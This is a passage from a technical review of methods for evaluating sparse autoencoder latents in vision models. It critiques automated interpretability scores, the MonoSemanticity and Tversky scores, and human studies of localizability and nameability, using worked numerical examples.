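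Pearson correlation passes the checks by Oikarinen and colleagues, but using it on a mixture of top and random images does not. The vegetation latent shows why. Chiaburu and colleagues print the scores for 11 of its squares, six from the first test image and five from the last. The actual activations are 4 or 5 in the first image and 1 or 2 in the last, and the simulator's predictions have a correlation of 0.94 with them. If the simulator had given every square in the first image one high number and every square in the last image one low number, the correlation would have been 0.97. So for these squares, a simulator could get an excellent score just by distinguishing the two images, without predicting where in either image the latent fires. Eleven squares are too few to show how much this affects the full AIS, but reporting a separate correlation within each image would show it.

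As a control, the researchers shuffled the captions among the squares, which reduced the mean AIS from 0.354 to −0.014 for 100 latents from one SAE. The captions therefore contain information about the activations, and the prompts or the distribution of the numbers can't produce the score by themselves. But shuffling across images removes information about both which image activates the latent and where in the image it does so. Shuffling only within each image would separate the two. Giving the simulator a label from a different latent would be another useful control. If a vague label such as "natural textures" worked equally well for many latents, we would learn little about any one of them from its AIS.

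The score also depends on the language model. With the same SAE, the mean AIS was 0.20 when a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters did both jobs, 0.35 with 12 billion and 0.33 with 26 billion. Someone who used only the smallest model would therefore have underestimated how predictable the latents are. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low AIS can't be attributed entirely to the latent, because the captions also lose visual detail. They suggest that newer vision-language models could do both jobs directly from the images.

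Some latents have no AIS, because a correlation is undefined when all the scores are zero. The averages leave out these latents, which were only a few of the 200 tested in most dictionaries but 36 in one. A comparison between dictionaries should report the number left out along with the mean.

### The human check on the AIS

Chiaburu and colleagues then tested whether the same images are easy or hard for people and the language model to predict. They used the branch and water latents mentioned earlier, which come from the same dictionary. For each latent, participants looked at five top-activating images with each square scored 0, 1 or 2, and described what the latent responded to. Participants then predicted the scores on five other top images and five random ones. This took 25 minutes on average.

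The researchers removed five of the 21 participants because their descriptions of both latents were missing or very unspecific, leaving 16. They also excluded six of the 20 test images because every actual score on them was zero, leaving 14. For each remaining image, they calculated an AIS for the language model and one for the participants. The correlation between the two was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

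This interval is very wide. Within it, the language model's scores could explain anywhere from about 2% to 75% of the variation in the human scores. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because images that test the same latent aren't fully independent.

Even a precise result from two latents would be very weak evidence on the most important question, whether the latents with a high AIS are the ones people understand. The language model scored 0.66 on branches and 0.88 on water, while participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Both found water easier, but two unrelated scores would agree on the order of two latents half the time. Both latents also had obvious names, and neither had a low AIS, so the study can't show whether people struggle with low-AIS latents.

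Removing participants who gave vague descriptions makes sense if they were careless. But some may have looked carefully and found no clear concept, which would be evidence against the latents' interpretability.

The check does provide modest support for the procedure. People and the language model gave similar names to both latents, and the language model correctly predicted all zeros for four of the six held-out images. A better study would choose perhaps 50 latents across the whole range of AIS and give each participant only a few. If the correlation across those latents were again 0.62, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.77.

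### Sorting images between latents

In a sorting test, a language model sees images that activate different latents and has to match new images to the right latent, without needing a written label. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* is a post accompanying the release of eight SAEs, each with 65,536 latents, for different layers of a CLIP model. It describes using a sorting test called Sort Eval to compare the layers. Layer 20 appeared to be the most monosemantic, ahead of layer 22, which earlier work had used more often. The post describes this finding as preliminary and not highly rigorous.

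A sorting test can't establish that a latent is monosemantic. Suppose a latent fires on zebras and soup. A judge who has seen both among the examples could correctly match a new picture of soup to it, so a polysemantic latent can still get a perfect score. The score also depends on which other latents the judge has to choose between. Telling a zebra latent from a teapot latent is easy, but telling it from a horse latent requires a much more exact idea of what each one represents. A layer with more near-duplicate latents will therefore score worse on a test that includes them as alternatives, though it may score well on one that pairs latents at random.

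### Adding weak activations and hard negatives

Two changes would make most of these tests more informative. The first is to include images that weakly activate the latent, as in activation-band sampling. These images show whether a label is too narrow, which is the main problem with the label "zebra".

The second is to include hard negatives, which are images that resemble those activating the latent but don't activate it. They show whether a label is too broad. Suppose the label "animal on grassland" fits 500 photographs, including the 192 photographs of zebras that activate the latent. On the test with 16 top and 16 random images, its expected accuracy is 99.4%, almost the same as for "zebra". If we replace the random images with 16 photographs of horses and antelopes on grass that don't activate the latent, "animal on grassland" misclassifies all 16, while "zebra" misclassifies none.

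The 48 zebra photographs that don't activate the latent are another kind of hard negative. They are evidence against the name "zebra" and may help to improve it. For instance, if they all show zebras from behind, the latent may respond to heads or to the stripes along the flank.

Hard negatives shouldn't simply be pooled with other images into one accuracy figure, because the figure would then depend on how many hard negatives the researchers chose to include. A test with 16 random activating images and 16 of those silent zebras would give "zebra" an accuracy of about 19%, although the latent fires on 80% of zebras. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results separately for strong activations, weak activations, hard negatives and random images. They can then calculate an overall estimate by weighting each group's result by the group's frequency in the collection.

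The choice of hard negatives shouldn't depend on the label either. Someone who thinks of the latent as a zebra detector will look for horses and may never think of pedestrian crossings. One solution is to use a vision model to find images that resemble the activating ones overall. Gu and colleagues did roughly this for the test in which one-sentence labels proved less useful than photographs.

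## What do monosemanticity scores measure?

Monosemanticity scores measure how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, on the assumption that a latent for a single concept fires on similar images. They need no label, so no person or model has to decide which images fit one. Researchers can therefore compute a score for every latent in a dictionary without human effort. Of the four claims in the first section, these scores are evidence only for similarity.

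### Replacing participants with a similarity measure

Researchers first developed such scores for ordinary network units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) automates the two-choice task, in which people see a unit's reference images and pick which of two new images activates it more. The human experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues had cost about $12,000. A simulated participant replaces the person and uses LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, computed from an image classifier's internal activations. It compares each new image with the nine that activate the unit most strongly and picks the new image with the closer match among those nine.

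Klindt and colleagues checked the simulation against people's answers for units in ResNet50, a convolutional network. In two of the earlier layers, it predicted people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71 (chance is 0.5). It did worse in later layers, so they restricted the rest of their analysis to an early one. This is a serious limitation for SAE research, which mostly studies late layers.

The simulated accuracy was often close to its maximum, so they preferred a simpler measure for comparing units. Their Interpretability Index is the average similarity between the five images that activate a unit most strongly. Directions found by a standard clustering method scored higher on this index than those from a small SAE. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which also automates the two-choice task for network units.

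An index based on five images has the same weakness as a grid of top images. It would give the zebra latent a high score whatever the other 495 activating photographs showed.

### Calculating the MonoSemanticity score

The MonoSemanticity score (MS), introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, uses every image in a collection and gives more weight to those that activate the latent strongly. Pach and colleagues chose this approach because latents differ in how specialized they are, so no fixed number of top images suits all of them. The calculation has four steps:

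1. An image encoder, usually DINOv2, turns each image into a vector. The similarity s_nm of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. The latent's activations are rescaled so that the lowest in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The rescaled activation on image n is ã_n.
3. Each pair of images gets a weight, ã_n ã_m. The weight is large only if both images activate the latent strongly.
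4. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

Suppose a collection has four images with rescaled activations of 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Images 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Images 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
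| Three pairs with image 4 | 0 | any | 0 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.95 |

The monosemanticity score is 0.95/1.70 = 0.56. Adding 96 more images that don't activate the latent doesn't change the score, because every new pair has a weight of zero.

The formula in an earlier preprint by Pach and colleagues divides the weighted sum by the number of image pairs instead of the total weight. For the four images this gives 0.95/6 = 0.16, and with the 96 inactive images added it gives 0.95/4,950 = 0.0002. With this formula, a latent that fires on a share p of the images can't score above p², so one that fires on 1% of them can't score above 0.0001. But the preprint reports scores of up to 1.00 for SAEs whose latents fire on far fewer than 1% of images on average. Those scores can't have come from the preprint's formula, although they are possible with the formula in the final paper.

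Anyone who implements MS from the preprint will therefore get values close to zero for almost every sparse latent, even when its images are very similar. A very low MS in another study may result from the denominator rather than from the latents.

### What a middling score can mean

Suppose the zebra latent has the same activations as before, with 10 for the top 16 images, 5 for the next 100 and 1 for the remaining 384. Suppose also that any two zebra photographs have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The top 16 images alone would score 0.8, but the MS over the whole collection is 0.31, because pairs within the top 16 make up only 2% of the total weight, while pairs with at least one image from the weakest band make up 60%. MS therefore reflects the mix of images at weaker activations, which a grid of top images doesn't show.

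However, it doesn't show why a score is low. Suppose a latent fires on several unrelated concepts, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on of its total activation, and that images of the same concept have a similarity of s. If it fires on many images, then approximately

$$\mathrm{MS} \approx s \sum_i p_i^2$$

The table applies this to four invented latents.

| What the latent fires on | Shares of activation | Similarity within a concept | MS |
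|---|---|---|---|
| Close-ups of koalas | 100% | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Close-ups of koalas, and some soup | 90% and 10% | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Zebras and soup equally | 50% and 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Things connected with Brazil | 100% | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The second latent is polysemantic but still scores 0.74. The zebra-and-soup latent scores twice as high as the Brazil latent, even though "Brazil" is a good name for everything that activates the Brazil latent. A high MS rules out an even mixture of unrelated concepts, since an equal split between two of them limits the score to about half. A score of 0.2 or 0.4 could come from either several narrow concepts or one varied concept.

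### Does MS agree with people?

To check the score against human judgment, Pach and colleagues ran a study with 71 participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each of 1,000 questions, participants saw two grids, each with the 16 images that most activated one latent or neuron, and answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the researchers used the majority answer.

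The majority chose the grid with the higher MS 82.8% of the time, assuming that differences in MS are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 56.6% for the closest scores and 100% for the most distant. The preprint's appendix gives the number of questions in each group and repeats the comparison with CLIP as the image encoder.

| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Questions | Agreement, DINOv2 | Agreement, CLIP |
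|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers balanced the groups, but large differences in MS are much rarer in a real dictionary. One of their SAEs had an average MS of 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.19. If its scores followed an exponential distribution, whose mean and standard deviation are also equal, two randomly chosen latents would differ by less than 0.1 about 41% of the time. At the agreement rates in the table, MS would then match the majority for about 67% of random pairs. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, since people would also disagree with one another about close pairs. The study gives stronger support for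 using MS to separate very consistent latents from very mixed ones than for using it to rank latents with similar scores.

The participants also saw only the top 16 images, taken from ImageNet's training set, whereas MS was computed on the 50,000 validation images, across the whole activation range. Using separate images for display and scoring is a strength. But the participants never saw weakly activating images, so they couldn't confirm that MS treats weak activations sensibly. For the zebra latent, they would have judged 16 zebras, and pairs of such strongly activating images contribute very little to its score.

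A simple control would be to calculate the average similarity of the 16 displayed images and check how often this score predicts the majority's choice. If it did as well as MS, the study would provide no evidence for including the other images. Another useful test would be to show people random samples from the whole activation range.

Participants also judged only similarity and focus. They did not have to name what the images shared or predict whether a new image would activate the latent.

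### The low scores of ordinary neurons

Pach and colleagues use MS to argue that SAE latents are more monosemantic than the model's own neurons. In the last layer of a large CLIP model, the neurons had an average MS of 0.0135. For a Matryoshka SAE with as many latents as there were neurons, the average was 0.16, and about 90% of the latents scored higher than the neurons did.

Much of this gap may come from how the score treats units that aren't sparse. A latent is zero on most images, so those images get no weight. A neuron can take positive and negative values, and the rescaling sets only its lowest value to zero. A typical image therefore falls somewhere in the middle of the range and gets substantial weight.

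A neuron can have a low MS even when the images that activate it most strongly all show the same thing. Suppose its top 50 images all show koalas and have a rescaled activation of 1, while the other 49,950 images are at 0.5. The koalas then account for only 0.2% of the total activation, so the MS is almost the same as the average similarity of two random photographs, about 0.01.

The real scores fit this explanation. The neurons in that layer all scored almost exactly the same, with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Hundreds of neurons are unlikely to be equally polysemantic to that precision. MS probably can't distinguish between them because each score averages over nearly the whole collection.

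The neurons may still be polysemantic, and the cellphones and rulers in one neuron's top images suggest that at least some are. A fairer comparison would set all but the 20 largest neuron activations for each image to zero, making the neurons about as sparse as the latents, and then recalculate the score.

The same concern applies to comparisons between SAEs. When Pach and colleagues varied the average number of active latents per image, the mean MS fell from 0.37 with one active latent to 0.19 with 10, 0.16 with 20 and 0.07 with 50. Sparser SAEs may learn cleaner concepts, but the score may also fall because allowing more latents per image adds weak activations that would be absent in a sparser SAE. Researchers would need to look at images from matching activation bands to separate these explanations.

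### Why the highest score favours large dictionaries

The main results table in the final paper lists the highest MS in each dictionary. This maximum tends to rise with dictionary size even if the typical latent doesn't improve. The fuller statistics in the preprint show this, and the table below gives them for Matryoshka SAEs trained on the last layer of CLIP.

| Expansion factor | Latents | Mean MS | Highest MS | Lowest MS |
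|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.22 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

The largest dictionary has the highest-scoring latent but the lowest average score. One reason for its high top score is that it has more chances to produce an extreme value. If one latent in 10,000 scored 1.00 by luck, a dictionary of 768 latents would have a 7% chance of containing at least one, while a dictionary of 49,152 would have a 99% chance.

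A second reason is that latents in a large dictionary usually fire on fewer images, so chance affects their scores more. If a latent fires on only two photographs, its MS is the similarity between them, and near-duplicates give it a score of 1.00.

The negative scores show that some latents do depend on very few images. Two vectors can point in opposite directions, which gives a similarity of −1, but three can't all be opposites, and their average similarity can't fall below −0.5. In general,

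$$\mathrm{MS} \geq -\frac{1}{n_{\text{eff}} - 1}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_n \tilde{a}_n\right)^2}{\sum_n \tilde{a}_n^2}$$

Here n_eff is the effective number of activating images, which equals the actual number if the latent activates equally strongly on all of them. The lowest-scoring latent in the largest dictionary scores −0.12, which is possible only if n_eff is at most 9.3, so its score effectively depends on fewer than ten of the 50,000 images. The latents that score 1.00 may also have only a few activating images, which happened to be similar.

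Large dictionaries aren't necessarily worse. Pach and colleagues point out that the number of latents above any given score keeps growing with dictionary size, even when their share falls. That number matters to someone who wants as many consistent latents as possible and can discard the rest. The average score, ideally weighted by how often each latent fires, is more relevant to someone who picks a latent because it fired on a new image. In either case, it would help to exclude latents with a small n_eff, or at least report them separately. To compare the best latents across dictionaries, researchers could repeatedly draw 768 latents at random from each dictionary and average the highest score from each draw.

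### How the image encoder affects the score

The encoder determines which images count as similar. It also sets the baseline similarity, since some encoders give high similarities to unrelated images. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average similarity between images in Mini-ImageNet, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. It was 0.07 for DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 (a vision-language model) and 0.52 for CLIP. Encoders with a high average are called anisotropic because their vectors cluster around one direction.

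In the experiments by Pach and colleagues, CLIP's neurons scored 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. The Matryoshka SAE with an expansion factor of 4 averaged 0.23 and 0.62. One way to compare these is to ask how far the average has moved from the neuron baseline towards 1:

$$\frac{0.23 - 0.01}{1 - 0.01} \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.62 - 0.48}{1 - 0.48} \approx 0.27$$

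So most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.62 comes from the baseline. An MS of 0.5 would be high with DINOv2 but nearly the lowest possible average with CLIP, so a score can't be interpreted unless the encoder is named. The two encoders still predicted people's choices about equally well in the user study, matching the majority on roughly 81% of the 1,000 questions.

Changing the baseline doesn't help with concepts that the encoder barely represents. Pach and colleagues show a latent for polka dots, which can appear on a dress, a mug or an umbrella. An encoder that mostly represents objects would probably give these pictures low similarities, so the latent would get a low MS even if it fired on every polka dot and nothing else. The same problem could affect the latents for motion blur, green images and "three" described earlier.

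Klindt and colleagues measured similarity in three ways: average colour, LPIPS and whether two images had the same category label. The clustered directions beat individual neurons on all three in the simulated two-choice task, but the advantage was largest for colour and smaller for categories. Calculating MS with several encoders or measures could likewise show which kind of consistency a latent has. A latent whose images match in colour but not in subject would then no longer look polysemantic. However, keeping only the highest score from many measures would make chance matches more likely.

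MS also partly measures how specific a concept is, with narrower concepts tending to score higher. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. The first three latents, which form the smallest nested dictionary, had an average MS of 0.06, while the last and largest group averaged 0.24. The images activating a latent in the last group also tended to show organisms more closely related in the biological classification. A latent for all birds may represent one concept as cleanly as a latent for flamingos, but it will usually score lower because its images vary more.

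Patch latents are also harder to score because the encoder compares whole images. A latent that fires only on wheels may activate on a lorry, a pram and a bicycle, in scenes that otherwise have little in common. Chiaburu and colleagues use max-pooling for their image-level measures. Under this rule, a small wheel in the corner can give a photograph a large weight, even though the photograph's similarity to others depends mostly on the rest of the picture. Comparing crops around the active patches would reduce this problem, but a crop can miss the cause of the activation if the latent fires elsewhere in the image.

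Finally, scoring CLIP latents with CLIP would be somewhat circular, as would labeling them with CLIP-Dissect. Pach and colleagues mostly avoid this by using DINOv2 as the encoder for scoring.

### Comparing images by their other latents

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no image encoder, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). It treats two images as similar if they activate many of the same latents. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, whose model of similarity compares the features two things share with those only one of them has.

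They count a latent as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training images. If B_n is the set of latents active on image n, the similarity of images n and m is

$$T(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cap B_m| + \alpha |B_n \setminus B_m| + \beta |B_m \setminus B_n|}$$

The numerator counts the latents active on both images, and the other two terms in the denominator count those active on only one. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, which makes T the Jaccard index, the number of shared latents divided by the number active on either image. A latent's TMS is the average of T over up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which it is active.

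Suppose a zebra latent is active on three photographs, along with three other latents in each:

- Photograph A: grass, sky and herd
- Photograph B: grass, sky and tree
- Photograph C: fence, people and hay

A and B have five distinct latents between them and share three, including the zebra latent, so T = 3/5 = 0.6. C shares only the zebra latent with each of the others, so T = 1/7 ≈ 0.14 for both pairs. The TMS is the average, 0.30. If the collection had no zoo photographs like C, the score would be 0.6, although the latent would be no more specific to zebras.

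The TMS thus depends on how regularly a concept appears in the same surroundings. Filus and Pokuciński partly intend this. They argue that a latent for bird wings will often fire together with latents for beaks and feathers, while a polysemantic latent will fire with a more varied set of latents. This is plausible for parts of objects, but a latent for polka dots or the colour blue could again get a low score because its concept occurs in many different scenes.

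They trained 54 SAEs on DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 and compared the TMS of individual latents with their MS, using each SAE's own base model as the encoder for MS. The rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2, and 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP. The two scores often rank latents similarly, but they rank them very differently on some CLIP SAEs.

In one case, MS and TMS ranked two DINOv3 latents differently. One latent fired on islands and musical instruments, and the other fired on a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. Both had an MS of about 0.3, but the more mixed latent scored slightly higher. Its TMS was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the other latent, which seems the more sensible order. But these are selected examples, and the study didn't compare TMS with human judgments.

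Filus and Pokuciński also found that latents with a higher TMS had less variance in the base model's vectors for their activating images, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.94. They describe this as an independent indicator. However, if the vectors have roughly equal lengths, low variance is equivalent to high average cosine similarity. The result therefore adds little evidence beyond the correlation with MS.

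The number of active latents also affects TMS directly. Every pair of images shares at least the latent being scored. If each image has K active latents and a pair shares no other latent, T is at its minimum of 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 and 0.008 for K = 64. Filus and Pokuciński report much higher TMS for TopK SAEs with K = 10 than with larger K, and some of that difference may come from this minimum. Leaving the scored latent out of both sets would lower the minimum to zero.

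This matters for their test of whether the scores predict how well a concept can be deleted. For each SAE, they trained a simple classifier on the latents to recognise the Mini-ImageNet categories. They then set the latents with the largest classifier weights for a category to zero and measured how much accuracy on that category fell. For each base model, the table shows the correlation across 18 SAEs between this drop in accuracy and the SAE's average score.

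| Base model | Latents removed | Correlation with TMS | Correlation with MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| DINOv3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| BLIP2 | 4 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

TMS does better for CLIP, the most anisotropic encoder, and MS does better for the other two. But the 18 SAEs differ in K, and K could explain much of both correlations. When an image has only 10 active latents, removing one takes away a larger share of the information the classifier can use than when the image has 64. A small K also tends to raise both scores. To show that the scores capture something beyond sparsity, the researchers would need to compare SAEs with the same K, or test whether removing a high-scoring latent has a larger effect than removing an equally active low-scoring one from the same dictionary.

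## What can people predict and describe when they are tested?

In the user study of the MonoSemanticity score, participants chose which of two grids looked more consistent, which they could do without understanding either latent. In other experiments, participants do tasks that should require understanding, such as picking a new image that activates a unit, pointing to where it fires or describing it in words. The first large experiments of this kind tested ordinary neurons, and a flaw in those experiments led researchers to design new tests for latents.

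### One task, nine models

Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-choice task to test whether people better understand the units of larger and more accurate models. They tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. About 30 people did the task for each unit. With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Participants did no better on units from any newer model than on units from GoogLeNet.

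But this was the easiest version of the task, with test photographs from the two extremes of the unit's range. For two models, the researchers kept the reference images and made the test photographs less extreme. The first step used test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which is still very high. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder versions. A high score in the two-choice task is therefore evidence that people understand a unit's most extreme responses, but only weak evidence that they understand the rest of its range.

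To use this harder version on latents, researchers would have to calculate percentiles among the activating images only, which amounts to taking the test photographs from different activation bands. The invented zebra latent fires on 1% of the photographs, so a photograph at its 99th percentile across the full set barely activates it, and one at the 95th doesn't activate it at all.

### Ruling out the wrong photograph

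The weakly activating reference images in the two-choice task can reveal the answer. If many of them show corn, and one of the two test photographs also shows corn, a participant can pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much this strategy helps. For units from two of the models that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, they replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These images should reveal almost nothing about the unit, so a participant who relied on them would be right 50% of the time. But 62 participants scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and 46 participants scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (51.3% to 55.9%).

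The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 had seemed slightly easier to understand. Colin and colleagues subtract each model's new baseline from its original score, and this puts ViT-B/32 ahead. However, subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction. A model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. If participants understand the unit in a share u of trials and get the others right at the baseline rate b, their accuracy is

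$$A = u + (1-u)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference in points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of trials understood (u) | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The models are tied under the second correction. Under subtraction, ViT-B/32 leads by only 3.4 points, which is within the margin of error of about 4 points if each original score is accurate to within 2. The control therefore doesn't show that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable model. In the control, people could beat chance without useful examples, and by different amounts for different models, so the models' raw scores aren't comparable.

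Elimination would probably help less with sparse latents. The images that activate a neuron least are a specific group and may well share a subject, such as corn. A latent is exactly zero on most images, so its nine "least activating" images would be chosen arbitrarily from tens of thousands and would seldom have much in common.

### Neurons against dictionary directions

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, people should do better when researchers replace the neurons with directions from a dictionary. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this in three experiments on two convolutional networks. However, their dictionaries did not come from SAEs. They used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates a table of activations A, with one row per image, as

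$$A \approx Z D^{\top}, \qquad Z \geq 0,\; D \geq 0$$

The columns of D are the directions, and Z records how much of each direction each image contains. Colin and colleagues preferred NMF because the networks' activations are never negative. An SAE can learn directions with negative values, which couldn't occur in the network. They also considered NMF more stable because SAEs are sensitive to their training settings.

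The researchers selected 80 neurons per network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the activations of the neuron's layer, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest across those images. Each participant did the two-choice task with either neurons or directions. In the second and third experiments, the researchers tried to stop participants from answering by elimination by choosing weakly activating images from the same ImageNet categories as the strongly activating ones, or from related categories. They analyzed the answers of 392 participants.

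| Network | Categories matched | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People did better with directions every time. For ResNet-50, the advantage grew from 4.7 points to 8.9 when the categories were matched. It should have shrunk if it came from people ruling out photographs of the wrong subject. The researchers looked through the trials and concluded that matching had only partly removed this shortcut. They didn't measure a baseline with uninformative images for either group, so some of the difference could still come from ruling out photographs.

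The choice of units also favours the directions. Most of the neurons were chosen at random, while each direction was the most prominent of ten. A dictionary learned from 300 images that already have something in common is an easier case than an SAE trained on a million varied photographs. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that directions learned from a whole layer's activations still need testing. Their result supports looking for directions instead of neurons, and *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion about AlexNet, an older network. We can't infer from either result how well people understand a typical SAE latent.

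They also report that the advantage of directions over neurons grows in deeper layers, because accuracy rose significantly with depth for directions but not for neurons. For VGG16, though, the correlation between accuracy and depth was 0.38 for directions and 0.24 for neurons, and with about 80 units in each group, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat better for ResNet-50, where the correlations were 0.35 and 0.09.

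Which model seems more interpretable can depend on whether people see neurons or directions. People did about equally well on ResNet-50 and VGG16 when they saw neurons, but significantly better on ResNet-50 when they saw directions. The researchers found that ResNet-50's directions are spread over more neurons, so a test of single neurons may underrate that network's interpretability.

### Pointing to a latent and describing it

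The 2026 study did use SAE latents, and it replaced the two-choice task with two tests that have no wrong photograph to rule out. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised models, which learned to classify images from category labels. The other four are foundation models, trained to be useful for many tasks, and are about the same size as ViT-B: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP, and SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from captioned images.

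They trained a TopK SAE with K = 38 on each model's patch tokens and chose latents by their importance to an ImageNet classifier. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Both tests began with an explanation consisting of a MACO image and nine photographs with their RISE heatmaps.

In the clicking test, which measures localizability, participants also saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the latent's "visual element" was most pronounced. The RISE heatmap of the new photograph served as the answer key. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and p_μ the corresponding share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

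$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click scores 1 on the highest value, 0.5 on an average value, and close to 0 on the lowest value. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance.

In the second test, which measures semanticity, participants wrote a short description of the latent and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers scored each description's plausibility by cutting a 96 by 96 pixel crop around the peak of each of the nine heatmaps and using CLIP to measure how similar the description was to the crops. These similarities are always low, and a description paired with crops for a different latent scored 0.19 on average. The researchers also calculated an agreement score, the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent, as measured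 by a language model. An earlier version of the paper by Colin and colleagues calls semanticity "nameability" and includes plausibility but not agreement.

The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the practice and attention checks. An extended abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, reports 228 participants in the clicking test, or about 40 per model.

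| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All six models scored well above 50% on localizability and above 0.19 on plausibility, so people learned something from the explanations. ViT-B scored better than every foundation model on all three measures. The earlier version of the paper claimed that foundation models score below supervised models in general. The current version limits the claim to models of the same size, which is sensible because DINOv3 and CLIP are within a point of ViT-S on localizability. But ViT-B is the only supervised model of that size in the study, so the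 comparison with foundation models depends on a single network.

DINOv2 had the highest confidence but the lowest localizability and agreement, and the second-lowest plausibility. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. The average confidence ratings are all between 3.38 and 3.68, so DINOv2's lead is small, but people were no less confident about it than about the other models. People who feel sure of the concept in a grid of images therefore need to be tested as much as people who feel unsure.

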